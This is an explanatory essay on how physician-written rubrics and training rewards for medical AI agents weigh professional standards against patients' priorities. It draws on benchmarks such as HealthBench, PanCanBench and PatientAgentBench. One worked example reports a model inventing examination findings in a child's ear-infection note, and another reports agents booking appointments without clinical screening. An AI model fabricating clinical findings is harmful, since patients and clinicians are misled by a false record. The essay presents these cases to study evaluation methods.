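# Professional standards and the priorities of patients and communities in the objectives of AI agents

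## How a rubric or reward comes to carry somebody's judgement

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on very large collections of text to produce text of its own. In a clinic, an agent might read a patient's record, order a test and draft a treatment plan. In an ambulance control room it might question a caller, rank the call and assign a vehicle, and in a planning office it might compare street layouts and recommend one. The agent's objective is whatever its developers train or grade it to achieve. In specialised fields, specialists usually write the objective. The affected people, meaning the patients, carers, callers and residents who live with the results, may rank the same outcomes differently, which raises the question of whose judgement the objective should carry.

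The objectives that matter most here are rewards and rubrics. A reward is a number that an agent is trained to maximize over a sequence of decisions. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth positive or negative points, for scoring an answer or a course of action. A grader, either a person or a second model, decides whether the answer or course of action meets each criterion.

### From criteria to a score

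The usual rubric score is the number of points earned divided by the positive points available. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation for one collection of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. To find the points earned, the grader adds up the points of every criterion the answer meets, including the negative ones, which describe faults. The score is then clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

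One of their examples shows how much the points matter. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user at the start to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The model's answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never told the clinician to call anyone, so it scored −3 out of 25, which was clipped to 0. Adding a sentence at the top that told the clinician to call the rapid response team would have raised the total to 17 out of 25, or 0.68. That sentence is worth 20 points because the rubric counts the same omission twice. Somebody had to decide to give calling for help that much weight, which may be right in an emergency.

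Even the floor at zero is optional. With it, a useless answer and a dangerous one can receive the same mark. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses the same kind of score but lets the result for a single conversation fall below zero. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, also allows negative scores, on the reasoning that a wrong answer with added fabrications is worse than an unhelpful one.

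### From a score to a training reward

When developers turn a rubric's score into a training reward, the rubric changes what the model does, whereas one that only grades a finished model affects which model people buy or trust. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure for medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The model under training produces 16 answers to each question, and a second model grades each answer against a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria written for that question. The weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the model.

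The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the others in its group. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. A criterion that all 16 answers meet, or all 16 miss, therefore does not affect which ones training favours. The relative size of the points matters so much because the rubric affects training through differences between the answers' scores.

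An agent complicates this, because it produces a chain of actions where a chatbot produces one reply. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put the two cases side by side. In the older setting the episode ends after one answer, and training maximises the expected score of that answer. An agent acts over many steps in a situation that it sees only in part and that changes as it acts. Training then maximises the expected value of a sum,

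r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

The developer must also decide what to score within the chain. One option is to grade only the final result, but *Dr.Credit* (2026) points out that every earlier step then shares the same credit or blame. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much information this discards. In early training of a small model on long tasks, 96.5% of runs failed, yet 72.2% of the actions in those runs still showed something useful, such as a valid move or measurable progress. The figures would differ for a stronger model. They instead score each step for new evidence gained, task requirements completed and invalid actions. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) grades a software agent's whole run once it is over, so two runs with the same outcome can receive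 different scores for how they reached it.

In a clinic, an objective that scores only the final plan doesn't measure whether the agent asked the patient anything along the way. Scoring the steps can correct that, but somebody then has to define what counts as progress at each one.

### Where judgement enters

The people who set an objective use their judgement in at least six decisions: which cases to include, which criteria to write, how many points to give each criterion, what limits to set, how much to discount later results, and which grader to use.

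Judgement first enters through the choice of cases, because training rewards behaviour only in the situations the model is given. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) used 823 cases to grade a tool that turns recorded consultations into chart entries. Of the cases, 60.6% were low acuity and 4.4% were high acuity. The team also generated 87 synthetic cases to cover situations that were scarce in the real records, including serious mental illness. Deciding how far to correct a sample in this way means deciding whose problems should count.

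Next, somebody decides what earns points. In the same project, every rubric had to contain one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what the chart already held. The clinicians were free to choose any other criteria, so a note would earn credit for being understandable to the patient only if a clinician thought to ask for that. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe a further choice at this stage. Many goals cannot be measured as stated, so the designer has to find a substitute, such as peak acceleration for the goal of avoiding collisions, and the objective leaves out whatever the substitute misses.

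Shah and colleagues also checked each rubric. Each clinician picked the best and the worst of several notes before writing a rubric, and the team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score over three grading runs was higher than the worst note's highest. This is a good test of whether a rubric reproduces its author's judgement, but it cannot show that other people share that judgement, and to a fair extent they did not. When two clinicians' rubrics ranked the same ten notes in the later experiments, their agreement on Kendall's tau, a scale from −1 to +1, was between 0.38 and 0.43. Ignoring ties, this means the two rubrics put about 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement arose because most notes were by then so good that small differences determined the ranking.

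A criterion's points express how much it matters. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, gives its rubric writers a scale: +3 for something without which the answer is fundamentally flawed, +1 for a "nice-to-have", and −3 for an error that makes the answer actively harmful. Gunjal and colleagues set their numbers by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one, so four optional merits outweigh one essential merit. Minor merits can also outweigh an essential one when every criterion has the same weight. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), equal weights rank a wrong answer about the capital of France above the correct one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

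Expertise doesn't guarantee sensible weights either, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more of the score to the criteria that an expert panel rated less essential. But the panel was a set of five expert profiles that a language model generated for each task. The result therefore shows that human experts disagreed with a model's simulation of experts, not which of them had the weights backwards.

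An answer can make up for a 10-point penalty by earning 10 points elsewhere, but a limit, or constraint, is something the agent must respect however much it would gain by crossing it. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, includes such a limit in its rubric: one confirmed violation of certain criteria cancels the credit that the answer earned on the others. Somebody has to decide which faults cancel credit in this way and which only lose points.

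The discount factor, γ, sets how much later benefits count. With γ at 0.99, a benefit that arrives twelve steps later keeps about 89% of its value; with γ at 0.9 it keeps about 28%. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, economists read this number as a person's willingness to trade the present for the future, while engineers often treat it as a tuning parameter that also helps the calculation converge. In the care of a chronic disease it is both. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) gives the example of a patient with type 2 diabetes who wants tight control of blood sugar before an important event and a more cautious regime at other times, so the right discount factor changes with the patient's wishes. The horizon also matters when treatment is demanding. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*,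 Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) model patients for whom a demanding recommendation today can make them less likely to follow one next week, an effect that an agent will ignore if it considers only the immediate reward.

Finally, the grader's own judgement affects the score, most of all where the rubric's wording is loose. Aich and colleagues list subjective language among nine ways in which a rubric can fail. Shah and colleagues found that their model grader gave almost identical scores when it repeated its work, but a consistent grader can still be wrong. Some developers also let the grader decide how to weigh the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tried a version in which the grader reads all the criteria and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. It did better overall than their fixed weights but was less interpretable, because the grading model makes the trade-offs internally, where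 neither doctors nor patients can inspect them.

### Standards, preferences and interests

People can put several kinds of things into these six places. A professional standard is what members of an occupation consider good practice, whether in guidelines, codes or habit. A preference is what a person wants or chooses. An informed preference is what the person prefers after learning the options and their likely results. An interest is what is good for the person, whether or not they want it. The examples below are illustrations, except for the caller's wish, which comes from patients' accounts in *Seeking ambulance treatment for 'primary care' problems*, a review of research on why people call ambulances for less urgent conditions.

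| | Medicine | Ambulance dispatch | Town planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional standard | A guideline sets a target for blood pressure | A protocol ranks calls by threat to life | A design code sets the width of a street |
| Preference | A patient wants to stop a tablet that makes her dizzy | A caller wants someone there quickly | Residents want to keep their parking spaces |
| Informed preference | Knowing her risk of stroke, she would accept a lower dose | Knowing that a nurse can ring at once, the caller would choose the nurse | Knowing the injury figures, residents would give up some spaces for a crossing |
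| Interest | A long life without disability | Effective care before the condition worsens | Safe streets and access to work and shops |

None of these is a safe default. The review found that callers' emotional responses did not always match their medical need, so an agent that served only the wish for speed could send vehicles to the wrong places. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives more general reasons for caution about preferences: people want things that harm them, they have wishes about how others should live, and those who have had little learn to expect little. Information corrects some errors, but a well-informed person can still want something harmful. Serving people's interests avoids that problem, but somebody then has to decide what is good for a person who disagrees. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that the user is often not the only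 person whose preferences and well-being are at stake, as is the case with a street or an ambulance fleet. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence of a person's values and reasons, but as a poor target in themselves.

### Two care plans

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights can matter. Experts score two care plans from 0 to 10 on three goals: reducing risk, preserving daily function and keeping the burden of treatment light. Plan A gets 9, 5 and 2, and Plan B gets 6, 7 and 8. The reward for each plan is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by a weight.

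With weights of 0.7 for risk, 0.2 for function and 0.1 for lightness of burden, plan A wins by 7.5 to 6.4. If the weights change to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and the facts stay the same, plan B wins by 7.0 to 5.3. When function and lightness of burden are weighted equally, plan A wins only if risk has more than 57% of the total weight.

The other choices can reverse the result too. With the second set of weights, leaving burden out of the rubric puts plan A ahead by 4.7 to 4.6. With the first set, the result changes if the reduction in risk arrives eight years from now while the other effects begin at once. A discount factor of 0.9 a year then shrinks the risk scores to 43% of their value, and plan B wins by about 4.0 to 3.9. A rule that no plan may score below 3 on lightness of burden would exclude plan A whatever its total. The scores also involve some judgement, because an expert had to decide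 how large a fall in risk deserves a 9.

Few people could state their weights as decimals, so the method of Shi and Knox infers them from a series of questions that ask people to choose between two invented outcomes. Someone who prefers plan A to plan B shows that three times their weight on risk exceeds twice their weight on function plus six times their weight on burden. Each answer rules out some of the remaining possible weights, and the questions continue until the estimate is precise enough. The calculation is the same whether a cardiologist or a patient answers, and the agent will be trained on the weights of whichever one the developer asked.

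## Who wrote the health benchmarks and what they reward

In health care, developers have mostly asked physicians. They first used physicians' judgements in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases for comparing models, and now use some of the same judgements to train models. Most later work builds on HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which uses the scoring formula described above. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

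Language models, not physicians, generated most of the conversations, and the developers filtered them for quality. The conversations fall under seven themes: emergency referrals, asking for missing context, responding under uncertainty, working with health data, global health, fitting the language to the user's expertise, and giving the right depth of answer. Choosing between treatments with a patient is not a separate theme, although some conversations may involve it.

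HealthBench Professional, a 2026 extension, adds a stage in which physicians adjudicate the rubrics, and it deliberately includes cases that are hard for models. It also uses far fewer criteria, an average of 2.16 per question compared with 11.45 in HealthBench, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026). When a question has two criteria with similar points, each determines about half the score, so the result depends heavily on which two the writers pick.

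### Cases, criteria, points and graders

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), built at Amazon, tests agents that act on a patient's behalf, whereas HealthBench grades written replies. One language model plays a patient with a health record, a personality and a request. The agent talks with this simulated patient and can use 15 tools to manage appointments, prescriptions, telehealth visits and the patient's profile. A jury of models then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 in six areas, including clinical safety, triage and conversational quality, using 102 criteria that apply to every conversation. In HealthBench, only 14% of the criteria apply to more than one case.

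The models differed most on triage, with pass rates from 32% for the weakest to 88% for the strongest. Agents often carried out an administrative request without clinical screening. The paper compares two hypothetical agents that both use the booking tools correctly. One books an appointment at once, while the other first asks how severe the symptoms are, notices a risk from the patient's medication and arranges an urgent telehealth visit. The criteria favour the second agent because they put safety ahead of speed. Many patients would agree in this case, but someone who wants a routine appointment may see the same questions as an obstacle, and the model playing the patient does not contribute to the score.

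Licensed clinicians checked the jury by scoring some of the same conversations. The jury's scores and the clinicians' were in "adjacent agreement", which normally means within one point of each other, 79% to 93% of the time. Clinicians agreed with one another no more often than that. The measure is lenient, since two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

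Patients and carers supplied the questions for only one of these benchmarks. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) used 282 questions that people had asked the help line of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, an American non-profit. The largest group, 28%, concerned supportive and palliative care. One person asked how to decide about a relative who was considering stopping treatment to focus on quality of life. The 3,130 criteria for judging answers were written by oncology fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, rather than by patients or carers. Two fellows worked independently on each question, a language model polished and merged their lists, and a third fellow decided which criteria to keep and how many points each deserved.

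Physicians did nearly all the work on Alibaba's ClinConsensus. A team of 141 built 2,500 cases from their own experience or from anonymised real cases, spending roughly 8 to 16 hours on each. Every case has exactly 30 equally weighted criteria. About 40% of the cases call for an answer to patients, relatives or other lay people, and the rest for one to professionals.

| Benchmark | Who supplied the cases | Who wrote the criteria | Who set the points | Who checked the grader |
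|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Mostly language models | Physicians | Physicians, from −10 to +10 | Physicians |
| PatientAgentBench | A generator of synthetic patients, whose realism clinicians assessed | Licensed clinicians helped to refine them | No points: a scale from 1 to 5 | Licensed clinicians |
| PanCanBench | Patients and carers | Oncology fellows, with a model editing and merging | Oncology fellows, up to 10 either way | Two oncology fellows |
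| ClinConsensus | Physicians | Physicians | Nobody: all criteria are equal | Two groups of physicians |

No patient-written criteria appear in the accounts of these benchmarks or of HealthBench Professional, though such criteria may exist elsewhere. Even lifelike simulated patients are no substitute for them. In *MEDPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) gave simulated patients memories and a score for each of 27 emotions, which a model updates after every message from the AI doctor. Other models then graded the conversations on 105 dimensions, which the developers mapped to the competencies that an American accrediting body expects of doctors in training. The simulated patient's fear or relief affects its next reply, but the standard for a good consultation still comes from the profession.

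### What individual criteria value

The guidelines for PanCanBench's rubric writers include a worked example in which someone asks whether there are studies of high-dose vitamin C alongside chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer. The rubric offers 44 points. An answer earns 10 for saying that a leading set of American cancer guidelines does not recommend the treatment and another 10 for telling the patient to consult an oncologist first. Describing the studies, which is what the person asked about, earns up to 14. Mentioning possible toxicities of high-dose vitamin C earns 1 point, as does mentioning interactions with other drugs.

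These points heavily reward keeping patients away from an unproven treatment and making sure a specialist is involved. Both are reasonable aims for a cancer this dangerous. But a patient who has already decided to take vitamin C might care most about whether it could hurt her or interfere with her chemotherapy, and those two facts together account for under 5% of the score.

Zheng and colleagues list 73 general criteria that their physicians consulted when writing rubrics. One is that a system recommending treatment to lay people will "briefly explain the purpose of the treatment plan to improve patient adherence". Most patients would welcome an explanation, but the stated reason for giving one is to make them more likely to follow the plan. A writer who valued the explanation because it helps patients decide whether to accept the plan would probably have asked for the alternatives too.

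Some criteria in the same bank serve patients' own priorities. They cover whether a system takes account of a person's risk tolerance and preferences, respects religious needs such as a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood transfusions, and avoids treating lay people as unable to make their own decisions. Physicians are therefore capable of writing patient-centred criteria. The physician who writes each rubric decides whether to include them, because the bank is a reference and not a checklist for every case.

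The criteria also differ from how physicians answer questions themselves. To set a threshold for their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians graded the answers. On average the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 models in the main test met between 39.6% and 52.1%, although their grader was stricter than the physicians. The comparison is rough because the two results do not come from the same set of cases. I don't take it to mean that the models are better doctors, because a rubric of this kind rewards stating every relevant point explicitly, and a busy physician writes a short answer.

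PanCanBench shows a similar effect among models. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low scores of Anthropic's Claude models mainly to their short answers, which covered fewer of the points the fellows wanted. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models. Both rubrics favour completeness, but neither study measured how complete patients want answers to be.

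### Where physicians disagree

To compare the model grader with physicians, HealthBench's developers also collected physicians' judgements of whether answers met 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. These judgements show how often physicians agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed all 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

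Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians disagreed a little over a third less often than they would have by chance. This calculation is rough, partly because some criteria are much easier to meet than others.

To find out where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas treated each judgement as 1 for met or 0 for not met and fitted a model with four parts:

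judgement = overall average + physician + criterion + remainder

The physician term captures how lenient each physician is across all cases, and the criterion term captures how easy each criterion is to meet. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgements, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%. These shares describe why some judgements are "met" and others "not met", rather than why two physicians disagree. When the researchers modelled disagreement, which criterion was being judged explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the method.

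The 2.4% shows that physicians are similarly lenient on average, but they may still have different values. If one physician is strict about answers that recommend too little treatment and another is strict about answers that recommend too much, their averages could be identical, and the difference between them would end up in the remainder. The remainder would also include inconsistency, where the same physician would grade the same case differently on another day. Because no physician graded a case twice, this inconsistency can't be separated from differences between physicians in what they are strict about.

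The researchers tried to explain the disagreement in several other ways, with little success. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Removing the votes of seven physicians whose grading stood out lowered the overall disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality, partly because a case with a split vote has a middling pass rate by definition.

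Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate group process, physicians had labelled some conversations as uncertain because they lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and others because medicine itself has no settled answer. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4% of cases where the medicine was unsettled and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Even so, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The result suggests that some disagreements would disappear if the cases included more information about the patient. That could include what the patient wants, though the study did not look at this separately.

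Borgohain and Mariathas also asked what kind of statement the criteria make. They sorted them into factual, procedural and normative, where a normative criterion calls for a judgement about what is good or appropriate. The 34 criteria use 30 distinct wordings, which contain 74 separate requirements, and 70.3% of these came out as normative. Three language models did the sorting by majority vote, and no physician took part. Any two of the models gave the same label 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65%. The usual correction for chance, Fleiss' kappa, is therefore

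(0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.43

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, which counts as moderate. Taken singly, the models labelled between 71% and 91% of the requirements as normative. All three therefore put most of the shared requirements on the normative side, but the exact share depends on the model. The result also says nothing direct about the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations, many of which may be more factual. Normative wording went with slightly more disagreement, explaining about 1% of it.

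### Why agreement among physicians says little about patients

Complete agreement among the physicians would show that they apply the criteria in the same way, but not that patients would too, because no patient gave a judgement. In the model above, anything that all physicians have in common goes into the overall average and adds nothing to the variance. If every physician marked down answers that supported a patient's wish to stop treatment, the 2.4% would stay as low as it is now.

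The actual figures show very little about how often patients would agree with physicians. Suppose every case had two physician graders, as 94% do. A patient grading the same cases would agree with exactly one physician in each of the 22.5% that are disputed. In the other 77.5%, she could agree with both or with neither. Her average agreement with the physicians could therefore be anywhere from about 11% to about 89%, and only judgements from real patients could narrow that range.

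The check on the model grader has the same limit, because it compares the grader only with physicians. GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that grades HealthBench, agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another, so it is a fair stand-in for a physician. If patients read a criterion differently from physicians, its grades will tend to follow the physicians' reading.

Asking patients to grade the cases would answer only part of the question. A patient might agree that an answer meets the criterion on referring emergencies but think the rubric gives that criterion too many points or omits what she most wanted to know. To test this, researchers would have to ask patients to write the criteria and set the points themselves, then check whether the resulting rubrics rank answers differently.

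### From benchmark to training reward

Gunjal and colleagues' method of turning rubrics into training rewards, described above, needs a rubric for every training question, which is expensive when physicians write them. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues at Optum, an American health-services company, looked for a cheaper method in *Health-SCORE* (2026). They reduced the physicians' criteria for one HealthBench theme (working with health data) to 29 general criteria that a developer can reuse on any question.

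They first used a model to group criteria with similar meanings. Domain experts then revised the groups, removed outliers and settled the final wording. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments, about 10% of the total, and agreed on 95% of them. When a new question arrives, a language model rates how relevant each of the 29 criteria is to it and keeps the relevant ones, about 11 or 12 on average. Training then follows much the same steps as in Gunjal and colleagues' method, with eight answers to each question, and the reward for an answer is

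r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where n is the number of selected criteria. Each s is +1 if the answer meets a desirable criterion, −1 if it meets an undesirable one such as giving harmful advice, and 0 otherwise.

This formula drops the physicians' points. In HealthBench a physician could give one criterion ten times the weight of another, but here every selected criterion changes the reward by the same amount. With 11 criteria, recognising a life-threatening condition adds 1/11 to the reward, and so does using the right headings for a clinical note. Harmful advice subtracts 1/11, so the right headings would cancel it out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights ignore differences in severity and suggest learned weights as future work. A developer can easily discard part of what experts supply, as happened here, and could discard weights from patients just as easily.

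Summarising also changed the meaning of the criteria. One of the 29 reads, "The answer should provide a combination therapy." That was presumably right for the patients in the original cases, but as a general rule it favours more treatment. The selection step should leave it out where it does not apply, but the model selects criteria by their relevance to the question, not by whether the patient would want what they require. None of the 29 is about what the patient prefers, though one on tests and diagnoses includes "considering patient factors". The choice of theme may explain much of this gap, because conversations about health data often involve tasks such as writing notes, where preferences come up less.

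Training on these criteria worked well by HealthBench's own standard. A small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.345 on held-out conversations from the same theme, compared with 0.321 when a language model had written the training rubrics and 0.278 when it was rewarded simply for following instructions. Yang and colleagues sensibly graded all of these models with the physicians' original criteria and points, so that a model couldn't score well merely by satisfying the 29 criteria it had trained on. But the reward also came from physicians' criteria, so the gain shows that the model moved closer to the physicians, not whether patients would prefer the new answers.

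One of their examples shows the change in behaviour. A user asks for notes on a child's ear infection in the format of a clinical record. The original model invented examination findings and scored −0.25. The trained model kept to the facts and scored 0.82. It also left out the original's advice to seek care immediately if the child got worse. This improves a chart entry, because the user had asked only for a reformatted note, but a parent reading the same text might have needed the warning.

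Other developers have reduced the physician's role further. Yang and colleagues describe InfiMed-ORBIT, which generates new rubrics for each case during training, and ClinAlign, which starts from physician-verified preferences. Farrow and colleagues report that OpenRubrics and RubricHub, two methods in which models write the criteria, both raised scores on HealthBench. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 write rubrics using the same instructions and sample answers as the oncology fellows. The average score was 17.9 points higher with GPT-5's rubrics, but 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking. Model-written rubrics may therefore be good enough for ranking. They look less suitable for training, which depends on differences between answers, because the best model already scored 95.2% on them.

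Farrow and colleagues tested how well these rubrics capture even the physicians' own concerns. They took a model's answers, planted a single medical error in each, such as a wrong dose, and graded both versions against the same rubric. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined a sample of the errors, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. Yet on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark, the two versions most often received the same score. On a measure where 1 means the original answer always scores higher and 0.5 means chance, HealthBench reached 0.599 and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. The ties occurred because the rubric had no criterion that mentioned the altered fact. Planted errors may differ from the ones models make by themselves, but the same gap in the rubrics would affect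 both.

Criteria written for a single question caught more of these errors than general criteria did, scoring 0.61 against 0.54 on the same measure. This is a drawback for any method that saves money by replacing specific criteria with general ones, although Farrow and colleagues did not test Health-SCORE itself. A reward based on physicians' own rubrics can fail to penalise a wrong dose, even though physicians care a great deal about such errors. A patient's wish to avoid a tiring treatment is at least as easy to leave out, since the physician writing the rubric may not know about that wish.

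## The case for objectives written by professionals

The argument for letting professionals write the objective begins with what they know. A doctor, for example, is more likely than a patient to notice a wrong dose. Physicians' rubrics have gaps, but this does not show that anyone else would write better ones. In its strongest form, the argument is that professionals should decide the weights and limits as well as supply the facts, because they answer for their judgements, owe duties to the people they serve, and have to think about everyone who needs help, not only the person asking.

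### Knowledge, accountability and duty

Harm can be hard to recognise without training. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, describe an 87-year-old woman with heart disease whose legs were swollen as a side effect of diltiazem, one of her heart drugs. The furosemide she took to remove the fluid was worsening her potassium deficiency. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem, lowered the dose of furosemide and reduced the number of pills, which successfully treated both the heart condition and the swelling. The patient could have reported her swollen legs and her trouble keeping up with the pills, but she would have needed some knowledge of pharmacology to connect the swelling with diltiazem.

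Professions use this kind of example to claim control over their own work. They argue, according to Freidson's *Theory and the Professions* (1989), that their knowledge is so complex that lay people can neither use it nor judge how well a professional uses it. Customers therefore cannot protect themselves by shopping around, and must rely on the profession's training, ethical codes and discipline. Freidson, a sociologist, reports this argument without endorsing it, and adds that professions' performance rarely, if ever, matches their claims.

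Accountability is supposed to make it reasonable to rely on professionals. *Trust and professionalism in science* treats professional autonomy and public trust as parts of one arrangement, which rules against negligence help to sustain. A doctor who gives dangerous advice can lose her licence or be taken to court, while a member of the public who wrote a bad criterion for an AI agent would face neither penalty. In some countries, courts also decide what doctors must tell their patients.

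But this protection is weaker for rubrics than for treatment. Licensing bodies and courts deal mostly with what doctors do to their own patients. A physician who writes two criteria for a benchmark is not treating a patient, and people may never trace an agent's bad advice back to her. To keep her accountable, a developer would at least have to record who wrote each criterion and why.

The argument from duty does not depend on the threat of punishment. According to *Profession and Professional Ethics*, people accept a profession's ethical commitments when they present themselves as practitioners of its expertise, and the oath that many of them take is only a reminder. Freidson's later work supports this idea. *Same same but different* summarises his account of professionalism as a "third logic", in which people with specialised knowledge organise their own work instead of being controlled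 by consumers or managers. In his 2001 book *Professionalism*, Freidson worries most that professionals will lose the independence to resist when others want to use their knowledge for profit and efficiency without providing its benefits to everyone in need.

This argument is strong when applied to AI. If physicians do not write a medical agent's objective, the likely alternatives include users' ratings, which may reward a pleasant answer over a correct one, and the developer's product managers, who may care more about cost or repeat use. A physician has a professional reason to object to both.

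In a 1989 article, Freidson explains that professionals have most control when their clients are numerous, unorganised and individually weak. When clients are few, sophisticated and powerful, they "call many of the shots". He cites a study of Chicago lawyers which found that lawyers at prestigious firms serving corporations had less power over their clients than neighbourhood lawyers had over theirs. Physicians who write rubrics for a large AI developer are in a similar position to the corporate lawyers. For example, when Optum's researchers turned HealthBench's criteria into a reward, they were free to drop the points physicians had assigned.

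### Other people in the queue

When an ambulance control room has one free vehicle and three callers who each want it first, asking them what they want will not settle who should get it. A dispatcher can compare chest pain with a broken wrist, and she knows that a fourth person may call in five minutes. In town planning, the equivalent of that fourth caller is someone who crosses a street every day but does not live on it.

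This is the best reason to give professionals some say over the weights as well as the facts. It shows that somebody has to compare the claims of different people, but an elected council or a panel of residents could also do that. A doctor can even be a poor judge of priorities in the queue, because her duty is to put the patient in front of her first.

Treating like cases alike also requires a common standard, because two people with the same symptoms should not get different care when one of them argues better. The disagreements among clinicians described earlier show that individual professionals do not achieve this consistency on their own. *RubricsTree* (2026) nevertheless uses HealthBench's consensus criteria for training, on the grounds that they are unambiguous and so give a reliable reward. Kaul and Khurshid point out that the physicians agreed that a criterion was relevant to a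 conversation, not that a particular answer met it. Consistency is therefore a better argument for written guidelines than for individual opinion, so it matters how closely physicians' criteria follow the guidelines.

### Tracing criteria to guidelines

Kaul and Khurshid checked this for HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria for 525 conversations that medical professionals started. They first used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to set aside criteria on non-medical matters such as formatting or asking for context, and confirmed all 150 by hand. An agent running on the same model then compared each of the other 985 criteria with a guideline or similar authoritative document. A criterion counted as grounded if the agent could quote a passage that supported it.

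| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The document does not mention the matter | 67 | 6.8% |
| The document contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| The document notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 0.9% |

After inspecting the results by hand, Kaul and Khurshid assumed an error rate of at most 3% and cautiously reported the grounded share as 86%. This is the strongest evidence that physicians' criteria reflect more than personal taste. Even if a few dozen matches are wrong, most of the criteria express something the profession has written down and outsiders can look up.

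However, the check starts from a criterion and looks for a supporting passage, so it cannot find recommendations that the physicians left out. With about two criteria per question, a rubric could be fully supported by the guideline and still omit most of it. The check also doesn't account for how many points each criterion carries. The 150 criteria it set aside include requests for context, which is one place where a rubric could reward an agent for asking what the patient wants.

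Kaul and Khurshid themselves see the high figure as a problem. Large studies put doctors' adherence to guidelines in practice at only 55% to 60%, so they suspect that experts facing an abstract grading task defer to documents instead of using their full experience. They also cite a study in which physicians followed guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, possibly because they took a more personal approach. But the high figure describes written criteria, while the lower one describes care. Some of the shortfall comes from outdated training, and a defender of professional standards could fairly reply that a rubric should describe good practice, not average practice.

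### Outcomes instead of opinions

Kaul and Khurshid mainly propose relying less on opinions and guidelines, and more on what happened to real patients. They would train models on long-term medical records and test whether the models can predict the results of randomised trials.

Supporters of professionally written objectives argue that agreement between judges does not show that they are right. In 5,105 HealthBench cases, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was factually accurate, and all three agreed in 66.2% of them. Assuming the unanimous judgements were correct, if GPT-4.1 was wrong in all the other cases, its accuracy was 66.2% and the clinicians' was about 88%. If it was right in all of them, its accuracy was 100% and the clinicians' was 78.5%. The agreement figures fit either extreme because nobody checked the judgements against an independent source.

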